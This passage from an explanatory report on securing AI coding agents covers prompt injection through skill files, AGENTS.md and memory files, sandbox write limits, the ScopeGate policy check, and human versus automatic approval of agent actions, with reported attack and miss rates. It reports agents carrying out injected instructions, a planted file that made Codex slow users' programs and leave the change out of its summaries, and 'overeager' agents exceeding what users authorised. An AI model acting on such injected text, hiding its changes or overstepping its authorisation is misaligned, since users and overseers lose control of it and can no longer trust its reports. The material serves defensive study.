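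Agents can also install unknown software without any malicious instruction. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a study of 8,265 text files that websites publish for language models to read. Researchers found that 120 of them referred to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. They registered a handful of the names and published packages that reported back when run. The first report came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen followed. Records of what had started the installations showed that coding agents, including Claude and Codex, were involved. The files were ordinary documentation with errors in it, and programmers routinely install packages that documentation mentions.

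### How often agents follow malicious skill files

The benchmark *Skill-Inject* (2026) measures compliance with a related type of file, the skill. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when it needs them for a particular kind of work. The benchmark adds malicious instructions to 23 skills for purposes such as document processing, payments and healthcare. Thirty of these instructions are so obviously harmful that an agent should never follow them. Another 41 depend on context, because the same action could be legitimate in one company and a breach in another. Pairing the instructions with real tasks gives 76 tests for the obviously harmful instructions and 126 for the contextual ones.

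*SkillSecurer* (2026), a paper on detecting such attacks, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the malicious part in 7% to 17% of attacks, and Google's Gemini models did so in 57% to 83%. Claude Opus 4.5 is now several releases old, so the figures are better evidence of the spread between models than of current risk. An agent could also get a low attack success rate by distrusting skills in general, which would make it less useful.

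Fixed tests can understate what a determined attacker could do. *SkillSecurer* cites an attack method, POISE, that succeeded 89% of the time against Codex running GPT-5.2 on a 25-task subset of the same benchmark. The attack's goals included changing configuration files.

*AgentSpy* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents, reports that malicious instructions worked more often when they directed the agent to run an accompanying script than when they stated the harmful action openly. Agents usually trust such scripts and don't always check them. A person who reviews only the skill's instructions would also miss the harmful commands in the script. *SkillSecurer* describes another benchmark, in which scanners that examine a skill without running it caught only 21% to 35% of prompt-injection and agent-control attacks, while detectors based on language models caught up to 98%. Those percentages don't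 show how many harmless skills the detectors would block.

### What reads the file next

The user may spot a wrong answer in a chat, but a file remains after the conversation ends, and people or programs that use it later don't see the exchange that produced it. How much harm the file can do depends largely on who or what reads it next.

An ordinary document, such as the extra copy of a summary, may have only human readers. The copy could expose information to anyone with access to the second folder, and a false record could mislead a reader into approving a payment. Someone still has to believe the record and act on it, which leaves a chance to catch the error.

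A settings or instruction file can change what an agent does in later sessions. In Forever Security's Codex test, the altered settings applied to the whole computer, so every later session ran the attacker's command, in any project. Deleting the planted AGENTS.md would not have reversed the change. In the Claude Code test, the user would also have had to replace the stolen login token, which the researchers could use to pose as the user.

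An instruction file's reach depends on where it is stored. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists files for a single project, for all of one user's work and for a whole organisation. An unwanted line in a project's file can affect every colleague who shares the project and may stay there for a long time. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company code repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never been changed after they were added.

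Text can also gain authority when an agent writes it to such a file. Suppose the colleague's note persuades an agent to add a line about keeping audit copies to its instruction file. In the first session, the agent reads the request as tool output from an unknown writer, but in the next it reads the same request as a standing order, with no sign that it came from the note.

Files that agents use as memory between sessions carry a similar risk. Cisco examined a version of Claude Code that loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, where the model treated them as the user's own words. Automatically extracted memories should have no authority under the ranking that Damianakis and Psounis compiled.

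Researchers at NVIDIA showed that a compromised software package could plant an instruction file, AGENTS.md, that changed how Codex behaved. The file contained instructions to add a needless delay to users' programs and leave the change out of Codex's summaries, according to daily.dev, a news site for programmers. OpenAI concluded that this was not significantly riskier than an ordinary compromised package. That is a fair point about the attacker's powers, since such a package can already run code on the machine. But the instruction file made the change appear to come from the agent, and a user who relied on the agent's summary would have missed it.

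A computer may also execute a file that an agent writes, such as a program that someone runs later or a startup file that the system runs automatically. Ordinary software then carries out the commands, so it no longer matters whether a model would recognise the pretext.

A file's format doesn't reliably show whether it can cause code to run. Google Cloud describes a real malicious settings file that a code editor reads when a user opens the project folder. An automated analysis found that the file led to hidden code being downloaded and run, and an analyst at Mandiant, Google's security company, confirmed that it was malicious. Security scanners had missed it for several days. An agent allowed to write such a file could cause code to run even without a tool for running programs, so limiting the agent to text and settings files would not prevent this. A safer rule also has to restrict which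 files the agent may create or change.

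## Limits on what an agent may write: an audit of three frameworks

Operating systems restricted which files a program could change long before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how such a restriction failed around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its home folder. Staff gave it permission to write anywhere in that folder so that it could update the file. The folder also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

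Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of permission. It had the user's permissions, which it needed to write the debugging output, and its own, which it needed to write the statistics. It could not specify to the operating system which of the two a particular write should use. With only the user's permissions, the write to the billing file would have failed.

The compiler could have checked for the billing file's name, but that would have left other sensitive files in the folder exposed. Refusing to write any user's output to the folder would have blocked people with legitimate access. Tymshare's rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". According to Hardy, each new permission made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs.

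Hardy's solution was the capability, which both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file.

The agent in the project folder likewise uses the user's write permission on a location that came from the colleague's note, but an agent is harder to fix than a compiler. Tymshare added a way for programs to state which permission they were using, and a programmer could write that choice into the compiler's code. A model would choose again each time from the text in its context, so the note could influence the choice of permission too.

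### Three frameworks that leave the check to developers

Mellafe Zuvic looked for the same weakness in three agent frameworks, which are ready-made code for connecting a model to tools. Two of them, LlamaIndex and LangChain (audited together with its companion LangGraph), are general-purpose. The third, the Stripe Agent Toolkit, lets agents use the payment company's services.

The audit distinguishes capability gating, which determines which tools an agent has, from per-call authorisation, which determines whether the agent may make a particular call with particular values. Despite its name, capability gating is much coarser than Hardy's capabilities, because it covers a whole tool instead of one file or account. An agent that handles refunds needs a refund tool, so capability gating can't stop it from refunding the wrong person, but per-call authorisation can.

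All three frameworks had capability gating by default, and none had per-call authorisation.

| Framework | Default limit | What the framework does with the model's values |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | A list of tools | Usually checks their format, then runs the tool |
| LlamaIndex | A list of tools | Passes them to the tool |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A list of actions, and the powers of the Stripe key | Forwards them, including the amount, the customer and the web address for redirects |

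Checking the format doesn't close the gap, because an attacker's account number is as well formed as the merchant's.

In a demonstration by Mellafe Zuvic, LangChain executed a fixed tool call that replaced a simulated merchant's payout account with an attacker's. ScopeGate, a check that Mellafe Zuvic designed, blocked the same call. In a companion demonstration, LlamaIndex showed the same default behaviour as LangChain. The demonstrations show what happens after a model has been fooled, but no model generated the calls, so they don't measure how often models are fooled.

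The finding concerns defaults, and a developer can add the missing check. LangChain supports an optional approval step, LlamaIndex lets tool developers build one, and a refund tool could check the recipient in its own code. The audit doesn't show how many finished products lack such checks. It covered specific versions of public code and didn't test any live service, so Stripe's own servers may run further checks. Mellafe Zuvic treats the gap as a reason to strengthen the defaults and does not report it as a vulnerability in any of the products.

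Still, defaults matter because a developer may not realise that anything is missing. A list of permitted tools is a security control, but it lets the model choose the account, the amount or the file path.

### ScopeGate's five checks

ScopeGate sits between the model and its tools. It receives the tool's name and the argument values, and compares them with a policy the operator has written. It applies five checks in order and refuses the call at the first failure.

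1. The policy must list the tool. A misspelled tool name fails here, as does a tool that the model has discovered for itself.
2. If the policy lists allowed values for an argument, the model's value must be among them. When the merchant's account is the only verified payout account, a call with any other account fails.
3. The amount of a payment or refund must be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
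4. Calls that change something may need an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request. Trusted software must supply the key, not the model.
5. ScopeGate refuses everything that has not passed the other checks, including any call that causes an error in ScopeGate itself.

A fault in an early version shows why the checks look for permitted values instead of forbidden ones. That version refused any amount greater than the ceiling, but it allowed a payment of NaN ("not a number"), a special value for which every greater-than test is false. The current version allows an amount only after confirming that it is a finite number within the range.

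The checks cover only what the policy specifies. If the operator lists no allowed values for an argument, such as the text of a message, the second check lets any value through. The ceiling applies to each call separately, so it would not have stopped the agents in the EAIR experiment, whose individually permitted payments together exceeded a quarterly limit. The published procedure confirms only that an idempotency key is present, so the payment system still has to detect reused keys.

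### A policy the model can't change

No language model takes part in ScopeGate's decision. Mellafe Zuvic argues that the policy also has to come from a source the model can't influence. An injected instruction can change the account in the model's proposed call, but it can't add that account to the verified list. If the model wrote or updated the list, the same instruction could change both the call and the list, and the check would approve the attacker's account.

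This requirement extends to indirect influence. Suppose an agent reads invoices and maintains a table of suppliers, and a developer later copies that table into the policy as the list of verified accounts. A false invoice could then lead to an authorised payment months later, although no model edited the policy. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy derive from model output at any stage, and that the policy stay fixed for the whole conversation.

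A rule in the system prompt does not meet this standard, because it is only text that the model may or may not follow. In Varonis's phishing test, the strict instruction file required the agent to verify senders, but the agent still sent passwords to a stranger. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, prompts and instruction files influence what the model tries to do, but only the software's permission rules determine what it can do.

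This kind of check also works regardless of why the model made a bad tool call. A pretext, a forged message or a hidden fault planted during training can lead the model to request a change to a payout account, and ScopeGate refuses the request in each case. But ScopeGate protects only tools whose calls pass through it, and it does not check what the model writes to the user.

### Zero failures in a small test

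Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 fixed calls that the policy should refuse. They included account names with altered characters, values of the wrong type, changed tool names, odd amounts and missing keys. ScopeGate allowed none of them.

Next, the model GLM-5.2 played an attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, 9 malformed ones and 2 legitimate ones. ScopeGate refused all the unauthorised calls and allowed both legitimate ones. In a separate test with two other models, it allowed all ten harmless calls.

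ScopeGate also blocked all ten unauthorised payouts that Latam-GPT attempted in the Spanish payment scenario. The model complied every time but caused no loss, which is the main attraction of this kind of limit.

These are good results from a small test run by the person who designed the check. The 48 fixed calls had already exposed the NaN fault, so the perfect score partly reflects a repair prompted by the same test. ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same call under the same policy, so its zero failures don't estimate a random failure rate. An attacker needs only one untried kind of call that gets through, and 40 rounds with one attacking model is a brief search.

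There is less evidence on false refusals. None of the ten harmless calls was refused, but if those calls are typical, the true rate of false refusals could still be as high as about 26%. A company would need to replay a large sample of its agent's ordinary work to learn how often a policy would wrongly refuse a call.

### One audit, three files

The same principle applies to files. In an invented example, an agent prepares a monthly spending report, and the operator's policy lets it write only in a folder called "reports". One document it reads mentions an audit, and the agent proposes three writes, each supposedly needed for that audit.

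| Proposed write | Who or what would use the file | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the summary in the reports folder | People who read the reports | Allowed |
| A new line in the project's AGENTS.md | Agents in later sessions | Refused |
| A new line in a startup file in the user's home folder | The system, when the user next opens a terminal | Refused |

The software compares each file's location with the policy and ignores the claimed audit, so it would make the same decisions if the audit were real. If an auditor had a good reason to want AGENTS.md edited, the user would have to make the edit or the operator would have to change the policy.

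Checking a file path is harder than checking an account number. ScopeGate compares a value with a list of exact matches, but a folder rule has to accept names of files that do not exist yet. A path can also begin in the reports folder and lead out of it, for example through a link to another location. The software therefore has to work out where a write would end up before applying the rule.

A reports-only policy suits this agent but would be useless for a coding agent, which has to edit files throughout a project. If the operator lets the agent write anywhere in the project folder, it can also change AGENTS.md, so the policy then needs a list of protected files within that folder.

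### Write limits in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex let an agent write to some folders and protect certain files. Both can also use a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around a running program. Their documentation described the following limits in late 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| What the sandbox covers | Shell commands and the programs they start | Commands, the programs they start, and built-in file operations |
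| Where the agent's commands can write in the sandbox | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The workspace, temporary folders and any folders the user adds |
| Protected locations inside the working folder | Claude Code's settings, skills and hooks, startup files, editor settings and parts of .git | .git, .agents and .codex |

An operating-system sandbox blocks writes that a check on the command's text would miss. A command to run a project's tests looks harmless, but the test program could write anywhere the user can. Anthropic notes that the sandbox still applies if a permitted command does more than its name suggests. OpenAI's *Sandbox* similarly says that users can rely on enforced limits instead of trusting only the agent's intentions.

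Both products use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Codex also has a sandbox for Windows, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes enforcement on all three systems. Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox on Windows unless the user works inside WSL2, Microsoft's built-in Linux environment.

Claude Code's own file-editing tools run outside its sandbox. Permission rules and a separate list of protected files restrict them instead. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the .git and .claude folders, startup files such as .bashrc, and configuration files for programming tools. In its ordinary modes, Claude Code never automatically approves writes to these, even if the user has written a rule allowing them.

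The protected locations include the agents' own settings, which fits Mellafe Zuvic's requirement that the model can't change the policy. If a command could edit Claude Code's settings, it could widen the agent's permissions for the next session. Anthropic also does not let a project's settings file turn off the sandbox's limits on files, because someone could then remove the limits by persuading a user to download a project.

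Neither company's list of protected files names an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the main project folder. These instruction files therefore get only the limits that apply to ordinary project files, although an agent in a later session may treat every line in them as an order. Programmers ask agents to keep such files up to date, so a complete ban on changing them would be inconvenient. But in the example of the three writes, the default protection would stop a sandboxed command from changing the startup file in the user's home folder and would not stop it from changing AGENTS.md. A Codex user can prevent that change with a permission profile, a set of rules that can make a chosen location read-only inside a writable folder, as OpenAI's *Permissions* explains.

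If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. An administrator can make Claude Code exit instead. Under Codex's permission profiles, which were still in beta in July 2026, Codex refuses to run commands under a policy it can't enforce. Refusing is the safer default, since a user who has turned on a sandbox may assume it is working.

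Claude Code also lets the model request to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. In most modes, a person, a second model or an existing permission rule decides whether to allow this, but in the mode that skips permission checks, the command runs without approval. Users who want to prevent these requests have to turn the feature off.

### Three hundred attempts at 1%

Attack success rates of a few per cent may look low enough to make such limits unnecessary. But if a pretext has a 1% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, then over 300 attempts:

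chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

On average, three of the 300 attempts would succeed. If training cut the success rate to 0.1%, the attacker would need about 3,000 attempts for the same 95% chance of at least one success. That is an improvement, but sending 3,000 emails costs very little.

The calculation is best read as a warning about scale, because it makes the strong assumption that each email succeeds or fails independently. A model that rejects an email once may reject the identical email every time. If one company in 100 has an agent that always complies and the other 99 have agents that never do, sending 300 emails to a single company has only a 1% chance of success, while sending one email to each of 300 companies has a 95% chance of finding at least one that complies. An attacker can also vary the wording, and a defender may notice a flood of similar messages.

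A write limit can block an edit even when an attacker has persuaded the model to make it. If three of the 300 attempts persuade an agent to try to edit a startup file, a policy that doesn't allow writes to that file results in three refused calls and no edits. The refusals can also alert staff to an attack that the model did not recognise, provided the software records them as security events. Mellafe Zuvic found that in LlamaIndex, a call to a tool that does not exist only returns an error message to the model.

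Limits can also fail. A flaw in the policy or the sandbox lets the same call through every time, so an attacker who finds it no longer depends on luck. But developers can reproduce and fix the flaw, which is much harder with a model that misjudges one email in 100.

### Harm inside a permitted folder

A policy based on location doesn't check whether a file is true or harmless. In the example, the agent may write a copy of the summary in the reports folder, so it could also put a false record of an approval there. If the folder is shared, the agent could expose confidential salaries by copying them into it. The policy would allow both writes, because the agent needs access to that folder to do its job.

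Limits on writing also do little to restrict what an agent can read. Unless the user blocks access, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including files that store passwords and access keys. An agent could therefore copy a secret from a private file into a folder where it is allowed to write. Codex turns off network access for commands by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This reduces the risk of leaks, but a colleague with access to the folder could still read the secret.

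In a coding project, the files an agent may write are often programs. Anthropic warns that any sandbox that leaves the project folder writable also leaves the project's code open to modification. The sandbox applies only while the agent's command runs. If the agent adds a harmful line to a build script, a programmer may later run the script with full access to the computer. OpenAI advises users to treat writes to scripts, build steps and shared folders as sensitive, since other people or tools may execute those files outside the sandbox.

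Neither product's sandbox covers every connected service, so an agent that can't write to a folder may still be able to post the same text to a company wiki. The write limits also don't stop files that arrive by other means. In Forever Security's case, the malicious AGENTS.md reached the Downloads folder without the agent's help.

### The cost of tighter limits

Hardy's complaint that restrictions broke legitimate programs applies to modern sandboxes too. Anthropic lists several tools that fail inside Claude Code's sandbox. Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, does not work there, and most database programs can't connect even to a server the user has approved. Merging two versions of a project can fail if the merge must replace a protected file.

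Users can get around these failures by excluding a tool from the sandbox, but the tool then runs with the user's full access. For example, Docker Compose starts programs according to a file in the project folder. If a user excludes Docker Compose, the agent can edit that file inside the sandbox and then use Docker Compose to start programs outside it, which undoes much of the sandbox's protection. If a tool needs only one more folder, Anthropic recommends adding that folder to the writable list and keeping the tool in the sandbox.

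A list of allowed values also rules out some work that people want agents to do. An agent that pays invoices would be most useful if it could take a new supplier's account number from the invoice and pay it. Mellafe Zuvic's rule prevents this because the invoice is untrusted, so someone has to verify the account and add it to the policy first. This check stops false invoices, but it will often delay payments at a company with many new suppliers.

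Tight limits can also save time. OpenAI says Codex can do routine work inside its sandbox without asking for permission at each step. A sandbox that fits the task protects the user and reduces interruptions, but one that is too narrow makes the agent keep asking for exceptions.

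## Confirmation before a write: Claude Code and Codex

When an agent asks for an exception to its limits, Claude Code and Codex can send the request either to the user or to a second model. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company began making the second model the default in Claude Code on 14 August 2026. It later extended this to every plan. OpenAI still advises Codex users to start with the setting that asks them for approval, according to *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page.

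### One write under eight settings

Suppose the colleague's note has persuaded an agent to save a copy of the summary in the second folder, which is outside the project. The table shows how each product handles that write under its main settings. It also covers a write inside the project folder and a change to a protected file, such as the agent's own settings.

| Setting | Inside the project folder | In the second folder | To a protected file |
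|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Claude Code, accept edits | Goes ahead | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Claude Code, auto (default) | Goes ahead | Second model decides | Second model decides |
| Claude Code, don't ask | Refused unless pre-approved | Refused unless pre-approved | Refused |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
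| Codex, ask for approval (default) | Goes ahead | Asks the user | Read-only in the sandbox |
| Codex, auto-review | Goes ahead | Second model decides | Read-only in the sandbox |
| Codex, full access | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

By default, neither product asks for confirmation before writing inside the project folder. If the note had specified that folder for the copy, neither the user nor the second model would have reviewed the write beforehand. An edit to the project's AGENTS.md would also go unreviewed. Anthropic skips confirmation for these writes because programmers can review them afterwards through version control, which records every change to a project. A folder of office documents may have no such record. For folders without version control, OpenAI recommends a read-only setting, under which Codex asks before any edit.

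Users can add their own rules. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, and a rule that requires confirmation still applies in auto mode. A user could therefore require confirmation for changes to AGENTS.md but not for other edits. An instruction typed into the conversation, such as not to publish anything yet, also makes the second model block actions it forbids. But that protection can disappear if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message.

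When the second model blocks an action, both products first return the refusal to the agent, which can look for a safer way to do the task. Claude Code starts asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route, and interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user can approve a single retry of a denied action, though the second model may refuse it again.

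### How people answer prompts

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Anthropic infers that many people approve individual actions by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether people notice harmful requests, so researchers have to plant some to find out. If five requests in 1,000 are harmful, a perfectly careful user would approve the other 995, or 99.5%. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

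Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous permission prompts by giving 1,053 paid professional testers coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

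Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many similar requests. Another possible explanation is that the testers who got through 50 prompts were quicker and less careful from the start.

The testers had no files of their own at stake, and Anthropic sells the product that did better. People may be more careful on their own computers, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

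Developers' accounts also suggest that many approvals get little attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about seven types of action. 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

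Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing the risks did not seem to help either, since 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who did not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly. The sample was not representative, and people may misjudge their own habits.

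Careless approval can damage files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. One prompt showed the name of a setup script, but not what the script would do. Reading such prompts more carefully would not have solved the problem, because they left out what users needed to know.

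### How often automatic reviewers are wrong

A second model doesn't get tired, but it also makes mistakes. Anthropic's reviewer first runs a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything the filter flagged. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the filter alone wrongly stopped 8.5%. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but also let more harmful actions through.

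The next table shows how often the complete reviewers missed harmful actions in the companies' published tests. "Overeager" means the agent went beyond what the user had authorised while trying to help.

| Reviewer | Test cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, early version | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code, early version | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
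| Claude Code, August 2026 | The testers' 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 7% |
| Codex | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic injections that run code, steal secrets or upload data | 0.7% |
| Codex | The same, plus deletion and data tampering | 9.8% |

The 17% miss rate comes from the most realistic set of cases, which is also the smallest. It represents about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. In one case, a user had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A pretext that claims approval makes the same kind of mistake more likely.

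The Codex figures come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), which also describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Without the reviewer, Codex would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after three.

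Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 indirect prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded, on average, against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer, so the test could hardly measure what the reviewer added. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with auto-review. Full access removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so either could account for the difference. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

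These tests mostly involve serious harm, such as stolen data or destroyed files, and provide little evidence about unwanted records. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer let through deletions and tampering mainly because the damage was not serious enough to block. Anthropic's default rules block writing sensitive details to a shared system without the user's authorisation. A reviewer might therefore stop a summary full of salaries from reaching a shared folder, but would probably allow a copy of an ordinary summary.

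### What the reviewer reads

In the design Anthropic describes, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of earlier tool calls. The colleague's note is a tool result, so the reviewer never sees its claim that an audit requires a copy. It sees a request to summarise some documents, followed by a write to a folder the user never mentioned.

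Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer, because a persuaded agent may argue convincingly for its next action, for example by claiming that the user has already approved it. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer was worse at catching overeager actions when it saw the explanations and tool results. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

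With this design, the reviewer can't confirm that the audit is real or that the user would want the copy, even when both are true. It also can't check whether the agent took a value from a reliable record or made it up. Hiding the note from the reviewer doesn't protect the agent. A separate scanner checks tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to suspicious ones, but it may miss an ordinary sentence about record keeping.

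The protection may also have changed since Anthropic first described it. Anthropic now says that Claude Code removes tool results from the review requests it sends. In many sessions, however, Anthropic's servers review the actions as part of the main model's requests, and the reviewer there may still see tool results. When Claude Code sends the review request, the reviewer also reads the project's CLAUDE.md, which gives users another reason to check changes to that file.

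OpenAI's reviewer, unlike Anthropic's, sees the results of relevant tool calls. It also sees the calls themselves, the user's messages, and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can look things up without changing anything. It could therefore discover that the request for a copy came from an unsigned note, which Anthropic's reviewer could not, but it would also read the pretext in that note. OpenAI's testers found cases where someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command. Neither company has published a test of both designs on the same model, so it isn't clear which is safer against a claimed audit.

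### What a useful prompt shows

A pretext can reach a human approver through the agent's explanation. If the agent says it needs to save a copy for the audit, the user takes this as the agent's own account and can't tell that it came from a colleague's note. The user may also know that the company has audits, which makes the request more believable.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which everything on the confirmation prompt is accurate. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can recognise the problem only by learning how the agent made the file.

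They tested four prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people per prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
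| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last version, the software showed the person a sentence above the buttons stating that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The software wrote this sentence from its own record of what the agent had done and linked it to the relevant events. The sentence did not state whether the action broke the user's limits.

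Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts may have helped further, but the adjusted difference was a 7.9-percentage-point fall, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. The volunteers saw far more harmful requests than a real user would, which probably kept them alert. Even so, people with the best prompt approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

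A prompt for the colleague's copy could apply the same ideas. The details below are invented.

| | Thin prompt | Useful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Path | "The audit folder" | The full path, marked as outside the project and readable by 40 people |
| Change | "Save a copy" | A new file, with its full text available to read |
| Origin | Not shown | The folder's name first appears in an unsigned note that the agent opened |
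| User's request | Not shown | "Summarise the documents in this folder" |

Software can't reliably determine why a model made a tool call, but it can find the first mention of a path in the conversation and check whether the user wrote it. If the user didn't, the confirmation prompt can show that someone else chose the folder. This doesn't establish whether the audit exists, but it gives the user a reason to ask the colleague or the finance department.

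For an edit to an existing file, the prompt should show the lines that would change. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected such comparisons were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings, though they may simply be more careful people. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also suggests showing whether the user could undo the action. The extra copy is easy to delete, but deleting it would not undo the disclosure once 40 people had read it.

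The wording of the prompt should not push the user towards an answer. The prompts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describe the action without recommending approval. An approval should also cover only what the user has reviewed. When Claude Code asks to change a file in a project's settings folder, it can offer to allow all edits there for the rest of the session. This saves time, but a user who accepts because one change looks harmless also approves changes the agent has not yet proposed. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish the work.

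### A thousand writes

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 writes, of which 5 are harmful. An automatic reviewer checks them all, misses 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 1% of the rest:

harmful writes stopped = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

harmless writes stopped = 995 × 0.01 ≈ 10

share of stops that are right = 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 9.95) ≈ 31%

About two stops in three are mistakes, even though the reviewer allows 99% of harmless writes, because harmless writes are far more common than harmful ones. If only 1 write in 1,000 were harmful, about 8% of stops would be correct. With the original share of harmful writes, stopping 0.4% of harmless writes, Anthropic's rate, instead of 1% would raise the share of correct stops from 31% to 53%.

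Whether a person can overrule the reviewer matters as much as these rates. If every stop is final, an average of 0.5 of the 5 harmful writes gets through, and the user loses about ten legitimate ones. If a person can overrule the reviewer, the legitimate writes can go ahead, but so can some of the harmful ones. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people shown the short prompt approved 55% of harmful requests. At that rate, they would release about 2.5 of the 4.5 harmful writes that the reviewer had stopped, so about 3 of the 5 would get through. That is slightly more than if people reviewed all 1,000 writes without an automatic reviewer, because nobody would check the ones the reviewer missed.

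With the best prompt, people would release about 1.1 of the 4.5, so 1.6 of the 5 would get through. Checking the 14 or 15 stopped writes at 33 seconds each would take about eight minutes. Checking all 1,000 at that pace would take more than nine hours, and few people would still be reading closely by the end.
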